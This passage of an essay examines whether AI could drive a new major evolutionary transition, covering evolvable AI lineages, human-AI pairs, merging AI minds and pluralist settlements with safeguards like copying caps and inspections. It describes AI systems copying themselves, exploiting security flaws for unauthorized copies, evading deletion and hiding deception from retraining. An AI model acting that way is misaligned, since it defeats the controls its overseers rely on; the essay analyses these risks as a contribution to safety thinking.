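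Societies can nevertheless suppress much of the competition among people who remain individuals. Bands have restrained bullies, and states have reduced crime among millions of strangers. But they have not removed the reasons to compete, because people can still have their own children, pass wealth to them and leave for another group. Restraint therefore depends on continued enforcement, and a sudden shift in power can undo it. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, the institutions that limited warfare deteriorated after young men obtained shotguns and M16 rifles in the 1990s. Enga leaders now seem to be restoring order, partly through the church and partly through coordinated response units.

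## Could AI bring about a new transition, and what would humans be in it?

Biologists and AI researchers have proposed several transitions involving AI. AI systems might evolve on their own and compete with people, people and AI systems might start to reproduce as pairs, or AI minds might merge with one another much as cells joined to form bodies. These proposals use "transition" in different senses, and not all of the transitions would suppress competition.

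### AI that evolves

In their April 2026 article *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. These are systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve by natural selection. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry helped define the major transitions.

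The danger depends on what selects the variants. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which variants succeed and control their reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. Engineers already improve some AI systems this way, for instance by repeatedly varying a language model's instructions and keeping the versions that score best. In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets a goal, and the variants that persist and spread become common. Variants can then gain an advantage by stealing resources or evading restrictions.

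The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes one of the article's examples, a digital ecosystem called Tierra that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. In Tierra, small self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive steps in copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheaters invaded them. None of these programs was intelligent, and Müller and colleagues think that evolving AI could likewise become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

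However, intelligence would make AI harder to control. Breeding AI for cognitive ability might make it better at escaping, unlike breeding cows for more milk. Incomplete control also favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escaped AI system has a million copies, and that each day they triple in number and defenders then delete 99% of them. After four days, about one copy is left. But if defenders delete only half the copies of a variant each day, it grows by 50% a day. Starting from ten copies, the variant would number about 50 after four days and more than 30,000 after twenty.

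Müller and colleagues see early signs of a major transition in AI's growing complexity, in new ways of combining what different models have learned, and in teams of AI agents that work as larger units. The new ways of combining learning fit the informational sense of "major transition" and the teams might fit the sense that concerns individuals, but complexity alone fits neither. They also say that AI does not yet maintain itself or evolve open-endedly, because people still maintain AI systems and limits on deployment constrain their evolution. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), adds that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so the trends in AI are not yet evidence of a major transition.

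In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry fears a transition in which AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". That would not be a transition in individuality, because humans would not become parts of a larger individual. AI lineages would compete with one another and with people for resources. Only human control over AI reproduction would suppress this competition, and the three researchers want that control to be central and complete. The outcome would be more like the rise of cyanobacteria, another of their examples. Cyanobacteria released oxygen that made much of the planet hostile to earlier microbes, although they had no goal of harming them.

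### Domesticated or feral?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this warning exaggerates how close the danger is. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) had compared today's AI to domesticated animals. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders can select against selfishness, and companies, regulators and customers mostly want helpful, obedient AI. They agreed that AI could become a grave danger if it "went feral", meaning reproduced without human supervision.

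Boudry answered the 2026 article in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and in a shorter letter that the same journal published in July. One of his examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves to produce new versions. Müller and colleagues treat it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry counts it as breeding because its designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to escape, pointing out that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

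Chess programs are a weak comparison because they can do nothing outside the game, whereas AI agents can write software and operate other computers. Boudry argues more convincingly that a selfish drive for self-preservation or dominance must come either from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and that today's AI has gone through no such selection.

The two sides also disagree about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that the many people who copy and alter these models resemble an ecosystem more than a farm. Online platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that help them attack others. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people, often without any plan, produced traditional crop varieties and dog breeds, and a criminal who selects for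 harmful AI is still pursuing a human purpose.

Breeding and an ecosystem seem to differ in degree. An essay at Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction, and so classes house cats as only partly domesticated. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models another intermediate case, in which people decide which AI systems receive computing power but the systems design their own successors. For suppressing competition, whether anyone can stop a variant from multiplying matters more than whether it serves somebody's purpose.

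Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would replace the two categories with an assessment of five properties:

- **Copying:** whether the system can start new copies of itself.
- **Inheritance:** whether prompts, memories, code or other traits persist.
- **Variation:** whether anything alters these traits, such as further training or self-modification.
- **Selection:** whether rewards, markets or survival favour some variants.
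- **Access:** whether the system can act on its surroundings, for instance through web browsers, cloud services or robots.

They summarize the assessment in one question: "Can this system become a lineage?"

Some systems already have the first property. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies on other machines. Although these abilities did not evolve, they make it possible for AI systems to evolve outside human control.

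Their reply also argues that breeding can go wrong, because testing a complex system's behavior cannot rule out rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, testing it 10,000 times has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion uses would lead to about 1,000 failures.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also selected for behaviour without understanding what produced it. He doubts that language models really deceive people, because deception in biology benefits the deceiver, and a language model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. In the earlier essay he argued that AI companies select against apparent deception by retraining models that show it. This helps if they detect most of it, but otherwise retraining favours whatever deception they miss, for the same reason that incomplete deletion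 favours evasive copies.

Boudry nevertheless expects AI to go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases it, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He doubts the result would be a catastrophe for humanity. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. One reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits bred into their ancestors.

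The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI needs people. The Cape honeybee clone would disappear if it ran out of colonies. The cyanobacteria had no such limit, because they did not need the microbes their oxygen poisoned. Self-maintenance may therefore be the more important of the two conditions that AI does not yet meet. An AI population that could supply its own power and hardware would no longer depend on the survival of the people it competes with.

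### A person and an AI as one individual

Brooks considers a close symbiosis between humans and machines a much clearer case and says it would "definitely constitute a major evolutionary transition". Paul Rainey, a biologist who worked on the bacterial mat experiments, argues that such a transition could begin soon. It would be egalitarian because the partners are unrelated.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers it far less likely that human groups will become individuals as insect colonies did. An outside authority would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to leave their group or have children outside it, and make successful groups split in two. Even then, people would gain by breaking their group's burdensome rules.

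Joining a person to an AI system would take much less. Suppose the law required everyone to have an AI device that learns from its user, and required parents to copy the contents of their devices to a new device for each child. Each person and device would then form a pair that differs from other pairs and leaves similar offspring. If some of the differences affected how many children people had, natural selection would act on the pairs. The law would be a scaffold, like the reeds that keep bacterial mats apart. Rainey expects the partners to become so dependent on each other that they eventually no longer need the law.

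Outside selection can hold unrelated partners together. Rainey describes an experiment in which researchers kept 60 communities of two *Pseudomonas fluorescens* strains, one glowing red and one green, in separate wells. Communities with equal numbers of both strains look yellow. Every two days, the researchers discarded half the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones of about 100 cells. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both strains persisted.

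The researchers had to keep selecting, though. According to models, the strains would eventually evolve ways to maintain the balance themselves, but the experiment did not show this.

Pairs of people and AI systems would also evolve very slowly. If pairs with a certain kind of AI had 5% more children than others, their share of the population would rise only from 10% to about 15% in ten generations, or about 250 years. Developers would redesign AI many times in the meantime.

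Another problem is that AI mostly does not spread from parents to children. When a company updates the software on millions of devices, the new version spreads whether or not its users have children. In this respect AI is more like the squid's glowing bacteria, which find new hosts in every generation, than like mitochondria. Rainey recognizes that outside influence on what parents pass on seems unavoidable, and fears that governments or religious groups could use it to steer people's behaviour. He also suggests, based on mitochondria, that inheriting AI from only one parent would bind humans and AI most effectively.

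Rainey accepts that the argument partly applies to simple tools such as hammers, since tools have long influenced human survival, but says that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately, so dependence could develop much faster. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects more generally to biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers have a kind of responsibility that does not exist in evolution. This objection does not settle whether selection could act on pairs of people and AI systems, but it does count against any suggestion that the outcome would be nobody's fault, since in this scenario legislators would have created the conditions for it.

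### When a product becomes a part

The partners in an egalitarian transition usually begin as separate lineages, but people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether something a lineage has produced can become part of a new individual. He calls this an autogenic transition.

Lineages often produce new things without going through a transition. Duplicated genes change how a cell works but remain part of the same organism. Language and tools have transformed human life without combining with their users to form new individuals. Contagious tumours have become separate lineages, but only as parasites. Rainey's closest precedent for an autogenic transition is the bacterial mats, in which cheaters that arose inside a mat became its means of reproduction.

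An autogenic transition with AI would require combinations of humans and AI to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits as units. The table shows the three routes that Rainey considers.

| Route | What the AI does | How the AI persists | Could a new individual form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | Influences human decisions and relationships | Developers keep updating it, but it does not reproduce | No, unless the combination also begins to reproduce |
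| Separate AI lineages | Evolves in partnership with people | It reproduces independently | Yes, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
| Inherited AI | Becomes part of how children develop | Parents pass it to their children | Yes |

AI that reproduces independently could develop interests opposed to those of its human partners. Rainey expects such partnerships to need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners, as many partnerships between species do. If children inherited AI from their parents, human and AI interests would align more closely, because an AI system that left its users with fewer children would also leave fewer descendants of its own.

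Rainey also suggests that businesses could become evolving individuals. They already vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring that resemble them. If an AI system contained a company's knowledge, routines and ways of making decisions, the owners or the system itself could set up a copy in a new location and recruit people there. Market competition would then favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably, and those businesses would tend to hire and keep employees who followed the AI's routines.

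This could happen much faster than selection among families, because it does not depend on human births. It would also give people less of a stake in the whole than mitochondria have in a cell, because mitochondria multiply with their cells, while employees gain no descendants when their company founds another. Businesses would still compete with each other, but obedience to AI would suppress competition among the people inside them.

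Humans might not control the new individual even though they created AI, because selection would favour whichever partner was best at coordinating the whole. When two microbes formed the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could similarly end up "relegated to an essential but subordinate role".

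Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing dependence could cause selection to act on humans and AI together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour in which humans provide reproduction and energy and AI handles information. Michael Hochberg is less worried about such a change than Rainey. He says in the same piece that it would not be "necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organization.

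That is true of the collectives, but it doesn't show that their parts benefited in any sense that people would care about. For example, body cells that leave no descendants of their own are still part of a very successful form of life. People may reasonably want to keep control of their own lives even if giving it up would make the larger system more stable.

A human and an AI could also reproduce as a unit without forming a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes an evolutionary individual from a cognitive individual, which would need further organization. A person could therefore keep a separate mind while losing control over decisions about work or having children.

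### Minds that merge

In a more speculative part of the 2025 talk, Beren Millidge imagines AI minds merging into "super-minds". Millidge argues that there are limits to how far empires grow, even though conquered land can supply troops for further conquests, because a pharaoh has to rely on generals who might seize power and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. AI systems could also combine their goals, or inspect one another's code and internal states, which would make deception harder.

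If these methods made coordination easy, minds could grow much larger, as living things did when cells formed bodies. Their parts could also specialize much more than people can, as liver cells do. Forming a super-mind from copies would resemble a fraternal transition, while forming one from different AI systems would resemble an egalitarian transition.

Unlike the cells of a clone, however, copies of an AI have the same interests only if their goals do not depend on which copy benefits. Two copies that both want to protect the same forest have no conflict, but they would if each wanted to be in charge.

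The minds might also stay independent, joining for a particular task and separating afterwards. Millidge compares this to slime moulds. The minds would keep more autonomy than the cells of an animal. But cheaters prosper among slime moulds when groups keep mixing, so AI minds that regularly changed partners would need some protection, such as a reliable memory of who had cheated before.

Even a permanent super-mind could suffer from what Millidge calls "mind cancer", in which some of its parts start reproducing for their own benefit. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the intended goals, would then be its defence.

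Distance makes this defence harder. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross a mind that filled a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit, and almost nine years to reach the nearest star system and return. A distant part would have to make most decisions alone, and its goals might drift. Millidge therefore expects the reliability of alignment to limit how far a mind with coherent values can spread. A mind that expected its distant copies to become rivals might not send them.

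Merging could also end with a single power, which Millidge raises as an objection to the whole picture. If joining the largest mind is always better than staying outside, everyone eventually joins, and a single power might last forever. Even a small risk of this adds up over time. At a hypothetical 1% per decade, the probability of it happening within 1,000 years would be about 63%.

Unlike a body, a single super-mind would have no rivals, so selection could not replace it with a better one if it were badly organized. It would have to find and correct its own faults, including any in its values.

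Millidge hopes that a merged mind would at least have broad values, because minds would refuse to join one that offered them nothing. Liberal societies grew similarly, by letting people with different beliefs cooperate. One method mentioned in the talk is to maximize a weighted sum of the members' goals, with more weight for members with more power. Suppose two members, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, want the same resources for different purposes. If each member's satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources, the sum is highest when the first member gets everything. If satisfaction instead rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each addition matters less than the one before, the sum is highest when the second member gets 10%.

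Humans might be in the second member's position, or have no influence at all. Millidge worries that people communicate too slowly to take part in a society of merging minds, and suggests connecting human brains directly to AI. This might let people take part, but it could also expose their thoughts to the monitoring that keeps the other members from cheating. Or people could rely on AI systems with overlapping values to band together against any that threatened them. Either way, people's influence would depend on having something to offer or some power to refuse, and a community that could not survive outside the super-mind would have little of either.

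## Would a pluralist settlement have the features of a major transition?

A pluralist settlement would let a community keep the separate existence it would lose by merging into a super-mind, and would mainly stop it from taking over other communities. The idea is older than modern AI, and most proposals build on a book published in 1974.

### A framework for many utopias

In that book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single society could suit everyone. The Fraser Institute's short guide to the argument, *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), lists some of the people he named, including Socrates, Picasso and Frank Sinatra. Nozick asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thought not, so he proposed a framework in which people can start, join and leave communities of many kinds.

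The framework is a minimal state that protects everyone's rights, but the communities inside it can be much stricter. The Amish can do without electricity, a kibbutz can share its members' income, and a religious community can organize public life around worship. Communities must only let people leave, and they can't force anyone to join.

Nozick expected wide support for his framework. People who simply want their own kind of community to exist can accept it, and so can missionaries who hope to convert everyone by persuasion. Only those who would force their vision on others have to oppose it. He therefore wanted a central authority, mainly to prevent communities from invading one another, but also to settle disputes and protect the right to leave. He left some hard cases open, such as when a community has paid for a member's education in exchange for a promise to stay, or when parents don't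 want their children to learn how other communities live.

### What could make the framework fail

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) adapts Nozick's framework to a world with advanced AI. Its model has two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its values as newcomers arrive and new generations grow up. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross the boundaries between communities. Combining the extremes of the two variables gives four outcomes.

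| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Closed enclaves keep their values, but nobody can leave | Communities stay distinct, and people can move between them |
| **Low integrity** | Cultures decay, and no outside influence can revive them | One culture absorbs all the others |

Ramsahoye wants the top right outcome. One culture could absorb the rest without anyone intending it, if its ideas spread better than those of its rivals. A country with a large lead in AI could also impose its culture, or everybody could adopt the same attractive utopia.

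A community's obvious defence against takeover is to close its borders and filter information, but this also traps its members and shuts out criticism, while staying open leaves it exposed. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of the article, calls this the symmetry problem. A settlement needs defences that block only hostile influence, and Aggarwal considers it an open question whether such defences are possible.

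Ramsahoye also wants the settlement to be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly all communities support it, a community that tries something else does worse. Even expansionist cultures might join, since a secure territory is better than a lost war, but they might only be waiting for a chance to break out. If attack is easier than defence, Ramsahoye thinks the other communities would have to exclude such cultures or even eliminate them.

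### Winning without an invasion

Carlsmith's 2025 talk raises a problem that a ban on invasion would not solve. His "locusts", which value only growth, are the extreme case of gaining an advantage by not caring about other things. More ordinary values can also be a handicap. A community may refuse to lie, spend resources on protecting frail humans, take time to reflect before acting, or work to keep its own values from drifting. A rival that does none of this can put more into growth.

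A small difference in growth rates can reduce a community's share to almost nothing. Suppose two communities start out equal, and one grows by 3% a year while the other spends more on what it values and grows by 2%. After 500 years, the slower community has less than 1% of their combined total. Nobody has attacked it or violated its rights, so Nozick's minimal state would have had no reason to intervene.

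Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least for locust-like values. A settlement might forbid creating agents with such values, or limit reproduction, military build-up and space colonization. He finds this kind of control frightening too, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to stop them from overthrowing him. An authority strong enough to prevent dangerous competitors from arising could become a tyranny or stop all progress.

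A listener suggested allowing every value system except that of the locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be smaller if only a few kinds of values were dangerous. But he sees constant pressure on everyone to become slightly more like locusts, because a community gains an advantage when it begins to value growth for its own sake. A ban at the founding would not be enough. He admits, though, that the argument is a little unfair, since it is based on the most competitive rival imaginable, and real competition might never produce one.

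### The features compared

The table compares a settlement with a major transition and with a policed mutualism, a partnership between species in which at least one partner enforces cooperation.

| Feature | Major transition | Policed mutualism | Worldwide pluralist settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Parts reproduce only as part of the whole | Partners reproduce separately | Communities grow and split separately |
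| Relatedness | High among the cells of a body, zero between the partners in a complex cell | Zero between species | None, but values may overlap |
| Shared fate | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Enforcement | Common, but less important among close kin | Choice of partners, rewards and sanctions | Essential |
| Closure | Bodies are closed, and biologists dispute whether early insect colonies were | Often open to new partners in each generation | No outsiders, but new communities can form inside |
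| Independent life | Lost | Often kept | Kept, at least at first |
| Selection between collectives | Yes, among many bodies or colonies | Mostly acts on each partner separately | None |

A pluralist settlement is not a major transition by the strict definition, because its communities keep reproducing independently and the whole does not reproduce. It could still share some of the features that limit competition within bodies and colonies.

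Communities are harder to count than cells. If ten communities have equal shares of a resource and one splits into ten, its descendants can claim 53% of the total. Dividing the resource by population does not solve this problem if members can be AI systems. If one of ten equally large communities doubled its membership five times while the others stayed the same, it would have 78% of all members. Like a body, a settlement has to control the multiplication of its parts or ensure that they gain nothing by it.

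**Relatedness.** Concern for other communities could partly substitute for kinship. Suppose a community loses 1 by showing restraint and the others gain 4 in total. If it values the others' gains 30% as much as its own, those gains are worth 1.2 to it, more than the 1 it loses. This is Hamilton's rule with concern for others in place of relatedness, *r*. But a single-cell bottleneck restores relatedness to 1 in every new body, whereas nothing restores common values once they have diverged.

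**Shared fate.** A war that ruined the planet would harm every community, but a war that one of them won might not harm the winner. Suppose a community holds 10% of all resources and could start a war that gives it a 30% chance of seizing everything but would otherwise leave it with nothing. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, war is worth 0.3 to it and peace only 0.1. If its satisfaction instead rises with the square root of its resources, war is still worth 0.3 but peace is worth about 0.32, so it prefers to keep what it has. The communities most likely to gamble are therefore those that value additional resources just as much however many they already have.

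A pluralist settlement most resembles a major transition in its enforcement, since in both cases many units can restrain a few. Enforcement may also be equally hard to see in both. Ågren and colleagues mention superb fairy-wrens, birds in which helpers assist a breeding pair. When researchers temporarily prevented helpers from helping, the breeding males punished them. Without the experiment, an observer would have seen willing helpers and no punishment. Similarly, a century without an attack could mean that a settlement deters attackers or that no community has yet been in a position to try.

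The many also have to be stronger than the few. The essay *superintelligence is cancer* describes hypothetical "super-cells" that multiply and adapt faster than the macrophages, the immune cells that keep order among ordinary cells. It uses them as a metaphor for both cancer and superintelligence, although it does not conclude that we are doomed. A community whose AI improved much faster than everyone else's would be like a super-cell, and a majority of communities might be unable to stop it.

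**Closure.** Boomsma argues that major transitions begin only in groups that new members cannot enter. A worldwide settlement has no outsiders unless there are aliens within reach, and Carlsmith suspects that life is too rare for that. But Nozick and Ramsahoye want people to be able to found new communities, and developers will presumably keep making new AI systems. These newcomers from within would make the settlement an open society by Boomsma's standard.

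**Independent life.** Communities might come to depend on one another through trade, as cities do today. But advanced AI could let a community produce its own energy, food and computer chips, which would make expulsion from the settlement a weak threat.

### A population of one

A worldwide settlement would lack selection between collectives, and this may be its most serious difference from a major transition. Animals have good defences against cancer because, over many generations, those with worse defences left fewer offspring. A single settlement, like a single super-mind, would have no rivals to outcompete or replace it.

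Biologists have had the same argument about the Earth. In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings together keep the planet habitable, somewhat as a body regulates its own temperature. W. Ford Doolittle objected in 1981, asking, "How does a species of one evolve?" (quoted by Leggett and Ball). Richard Dawkins made a similar point the next year, in a passage that appears in *Planetary cybernetics timeline*. For selection to have produced such a planet, he wrote, the universe would have to be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, and successful planets would have to spawn copies of their life on new ones.

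Doolittle later changed his mind. *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* argues that natural selection can work through differences in how long things persist, as well as in how much they reproduce. But this is not the usual account of selection. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle still holds that Gaia does not reproduce, and that the hypothesis makes sense to Darwinians only if they extend their theory in this or a similar way.

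Selection by persistence would not help the founders of a settlement much, because they have only one attempt. Suppose that half of all possible designs are sturdy, with a 0.1% risk of collapse each year, and the other half are fragile, with a 2% risk. If the founders choose blindly, their settlement has a 52% chance of lasting a century. If it does last, people looking back can be 87% confident that its design was sturdy.

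Unlike evolution, however, people can foresee some failures, learn from the collapse of earlier institutions, and change a rule that works badly before it causes a disaster. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a worldwide agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded without having to outcompete a rival agreement. It was an easier case, though, because good substitutes became available and no country could gain global dominance by producing refrigerants.

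Nozick thought people and their relationships were so complex that a planner was "enormously unlikely" to arrive at the best society by thinking about it. He preferred a filter, in which people try out many communities and abandon those they dislike. This filter has an advantage over biological evolution, because people can remember a rejected idea and try it again when conditions change. The filter tests the communities but not the framework around them, since there is only one framework. Nozick suggested in a footnote that different parts of a country could try slightly different versions of the framework under some common rules.

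Regional versions of the settlement would bring back some of the benefits of having rivals. If each of three regions had a 20% chance of failing within a century, and the failures were independent, the chance that all three failed would be 0.8%. But the failures might well not be independent, because an expansionist community that captured one region could use that region's resources against the others. Making the regions more separate would protect better against a common failure, but it would also make them more like the competing powers the settlement was supposed to restrain.

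Foresight therefore substitutes well for selection where failures are gradual and visible, as with rules about trade or migration, but much less well against a takeover that a community prepares in secret, because the first failure may leave no chance to correct the rules.

### Can variety survive?

Another objection is that bodies prevent conflict among their cells by making them genetically alike, which is the opposite of what pluralists want. Unlike cells, which differ only in the work they do, communities would also differ in their goals.

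A pluralist settlement seems able to have the features of a major transition, because the egalitarian transitions did not require the cooperating units to be alike. Fair meiosis lets different genes cooperate while remaining different, and the complex cell began with two unrelated microbes.

But their partnership changed the partners. Many of the smaller partners' genes have either disappeared or moved into the larger partner's genome. Ågren and colleagues report that the mitochondria of most animals now have only a dozen or so genes of their own. In the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, close to a fifth of the genes in the nucleus originally came from chloroplasts.

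Hosts may also suppress variety within a partner species. Some termites pass on only one strain of the fungus they farm, probably because several strains would compete, and leafcutter ants weed other strains out of their fungus gardens. A settlement built on this pattern might preserve a few very different civilizations while discouraging dissent inside each, which in Ramsahoye's model would be a world of closed enclaves.

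The egalitarian transitions show that very different partners can cooperate for a very long time if the same outcome benefits them all, but not that partners with conflicting aims can do so and remain what they were.

### How much autonomy would communities lose?

A damaged cell may destroy itself for the good of the body, but no community would agree to destroy itself for the good of the whole settlement. Nozick's framework rests on the opposite principle, that people are not resources for others to use.

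A settlement could require much less. It could take away a community's power to conquer or outgrow the others and leave it free to choose its own religion, schools and economy. Fair meiosis is similarly narrow because it does not determine what a chromosome's genes do in the body.

A narrow rule may still require broad powers. To find out whether a community is secretly preparing a takeover, inspectors might need access to its computers, laboratories and factories. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* discusses the philosopher Chandran Kukathas's objection that even Nozick's minimal state may be too intrusive. The state has to collect taxes, which could ruin communities with little surplus. A community that produces 100 and needs 97 to survive cannot pay a 5% tax. The state must also decide what the right to leave involves. Kukathas concludes that anarchy would better protect the diversity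 of communities. That may be true of communities that mostly want to be left alone, but anarchy offers no obvious protection from one that wants to rule the rest.

A community's autonomy can also conflict with its members' autonomy. Ramsahoye would allow non-violent intervention against regimes that trap their members. But a regime with advanced AI might not need to trap them, because it could shape their minds so that they never wanted to leave. The right to leave would then not protect them, and outsiders could help only by interfering in how the community raises its children or designs its AI systems.

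These are good reasons not to want a complete transition, in which the communities could no longer live apart, but they do not rule out a settlement that stops well before that point. Okasha points out that intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable in their own right.

### Fitness is not value

Mitochondria are very successful by a biologist's standard, despite everything they have lost. A community that grew a thousandfold while abandoning everything it once cared about would also be successful by that standard. A major transition can keep a lineage going, but most of its members have no values, and nothing in the process protects the values of those that do.

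Carlsmith's talk suggests a partial answer. He distinguishes the labour that gets something done, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, only the guard has to be strong. AI systems might likewise do the competing for a community that devotes itself to art or to caring for the weak. If the settlement also limited growth, spending on these things would not make the community fall behind. In the example of the two communities, a common limit of 2% a year would have left each with half the total after 500 years.

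A community that no longer has to compete can still lose its values through chance, persuasion or mistakes in passing them on. If 2% of a belief's holders gave it up each generation and nobody took it up again, only about 36% would still hold it after 50 generations. This is why integrity and permeability are separate variables in Ramsahoye's model. Stopping invasions does not ensure that a community's children will share its values. Perfect preservation would not be ideal either, because it would lock in the community's mistakes.

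The objection therefore stands. A settlement could copy every method bodies use against cheaters and still fail at its purpose, unless its members could also pass on their values and revise them for good reasons.

### Is a policed mutualism the closer match?

A policed mutualism is a closer match for a pluralist settlement than a body is, because its partners stay separate and need not resemble one another or give up their own ways of life.

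The comparison also weakens the argument from a population of one. The bobtail squid's sanctions against dark bacteria could evolve without selection acting on the partnership as a whole, because squid with better defences left more offspring. Communities within a single settlement could similarly improve their defences by copying the neighbours that protected themselves best. But this works only for methods that benefit the community using them. A community that policed distant cheaters would supply all the resources and get only a small part of the benefit, so others would have little reason to copy it.

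Partners in a mutualism usually exchange things that one has and the other lacks. A bumblebee, for example, gets nectar from a flower and carries its pollen. Communities in a pluralist settlement would often want the same land, energy and computing power. They would be more like the many bacteria inside one squid, which compete for the same food, but they would have no host to limit the competition.

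The other difference is that many partners in a mutualism can leave. Ågren and colleagues note that a bumblebee that gets too little nectar from a plant can remember that plant and not return. A community can likewise stop trading with a neighbour, but it can't choose not to be attacked. It can only try to change an aggressor's behaviour, by deterrence, by force or by offering something in return.

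A settlement is closer to a policed mutualism than to a major transition. The resemblance is strongest in trade, where communities can choose their partners and refuse to deal with cheaters. For protection against attack, mutual policing among worker bees or genes is a better model, because a majority restrains a few of its own kind and no host is needed. But a worker bee that eats another worker's egg helps a queen who is usually her mother, and a gene that silences a cheater protects a body it cannot leave. Communities that policed one another would have neither the kinship nor the shared body that favors policing in these cases.

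## Which safeguards against cheaters could work among AI-empowered communities?

Bodies, insect colonies and partnerships between species suppress cheaters only under certain conditions. Communities with advanced AI would have to reproduce those conditions or find substitutes. Suppose a settlement among ten communities limits each to a million AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). If one community secretly lets its number grow by 10% a month, it will have about 3.1 million agents after one year and 9.8 million after two, more than the other nine combined.

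| Safeguard | What makes it work in biology | Counterpart among communities |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reproduction | Parts cannot multiply outside the whole | A cap on copies of AI systems |
| Shared fate | Parts leave descendants only if the whole does | Dependence on one another |
| Mutual policing | Those who police gain more than they lose, and they are stronger than the cheaters | Joint inspections and penalties |
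| Partner choice and sanctions | Partners can withhold something that cheaters need | Exclusion from trade |
| Equal chances | No part can influence the draw | Lotteries and fixed shares |
| Layered defences | The layers fail independently | Several kinds of monitoring |

### Limits on copying

*Evolutionary Connectionism* points out that changes that stop parts from replicating independently also suppress differences in fitness among them. A cap on copying would do the same for communities if nobody could exceed it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete human control over AI reproduction. Even their critic Boudry agrees in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the danger depends on who controls that reproduction and on what selection favours.

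Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, argue that regulation should not wait for proof. They cite the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. For pluralists, however, central control over all copying would have a serious drawback, because whoever held it could decide which communities grow and might use it to make one set of values permanent. A settlement could divide this power by requiring several communities to approve any community's growth.

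Rana and Singh propose more specific checks. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, including its instructions, memory and later modifications. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its issuer could revoke. Agents could not acquire cloud computing by themselves or start new copies without supervision, and independent logs would record their riskiest actions.

These checks work best against agents that multiply without their owners' consent. The community in the example wants the extra copies and keeps its own records, so other communities would have to monitor the chips and electricity that agents need, which are harder to leave out of a register. If each monthly inspection independently has a 5% chance of finding the hidden agents, the community has a 29% chance of escaping detection for two years. With a 20% chance per inspection, that falls to about 0.5%.

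A cap on authorized agents also limits unauthorized ones. Cadotte's *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) proves that a growing authorized population can produce unauthorized copies that accumulate without limit, even if each copy leaves fewer than one successor on average. If the authorized population instead stays constant and produces 100 unauthorized copies per generation, each leaving half a successor on average, the number of unauthorized copies settles at 200.

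### Shared fate

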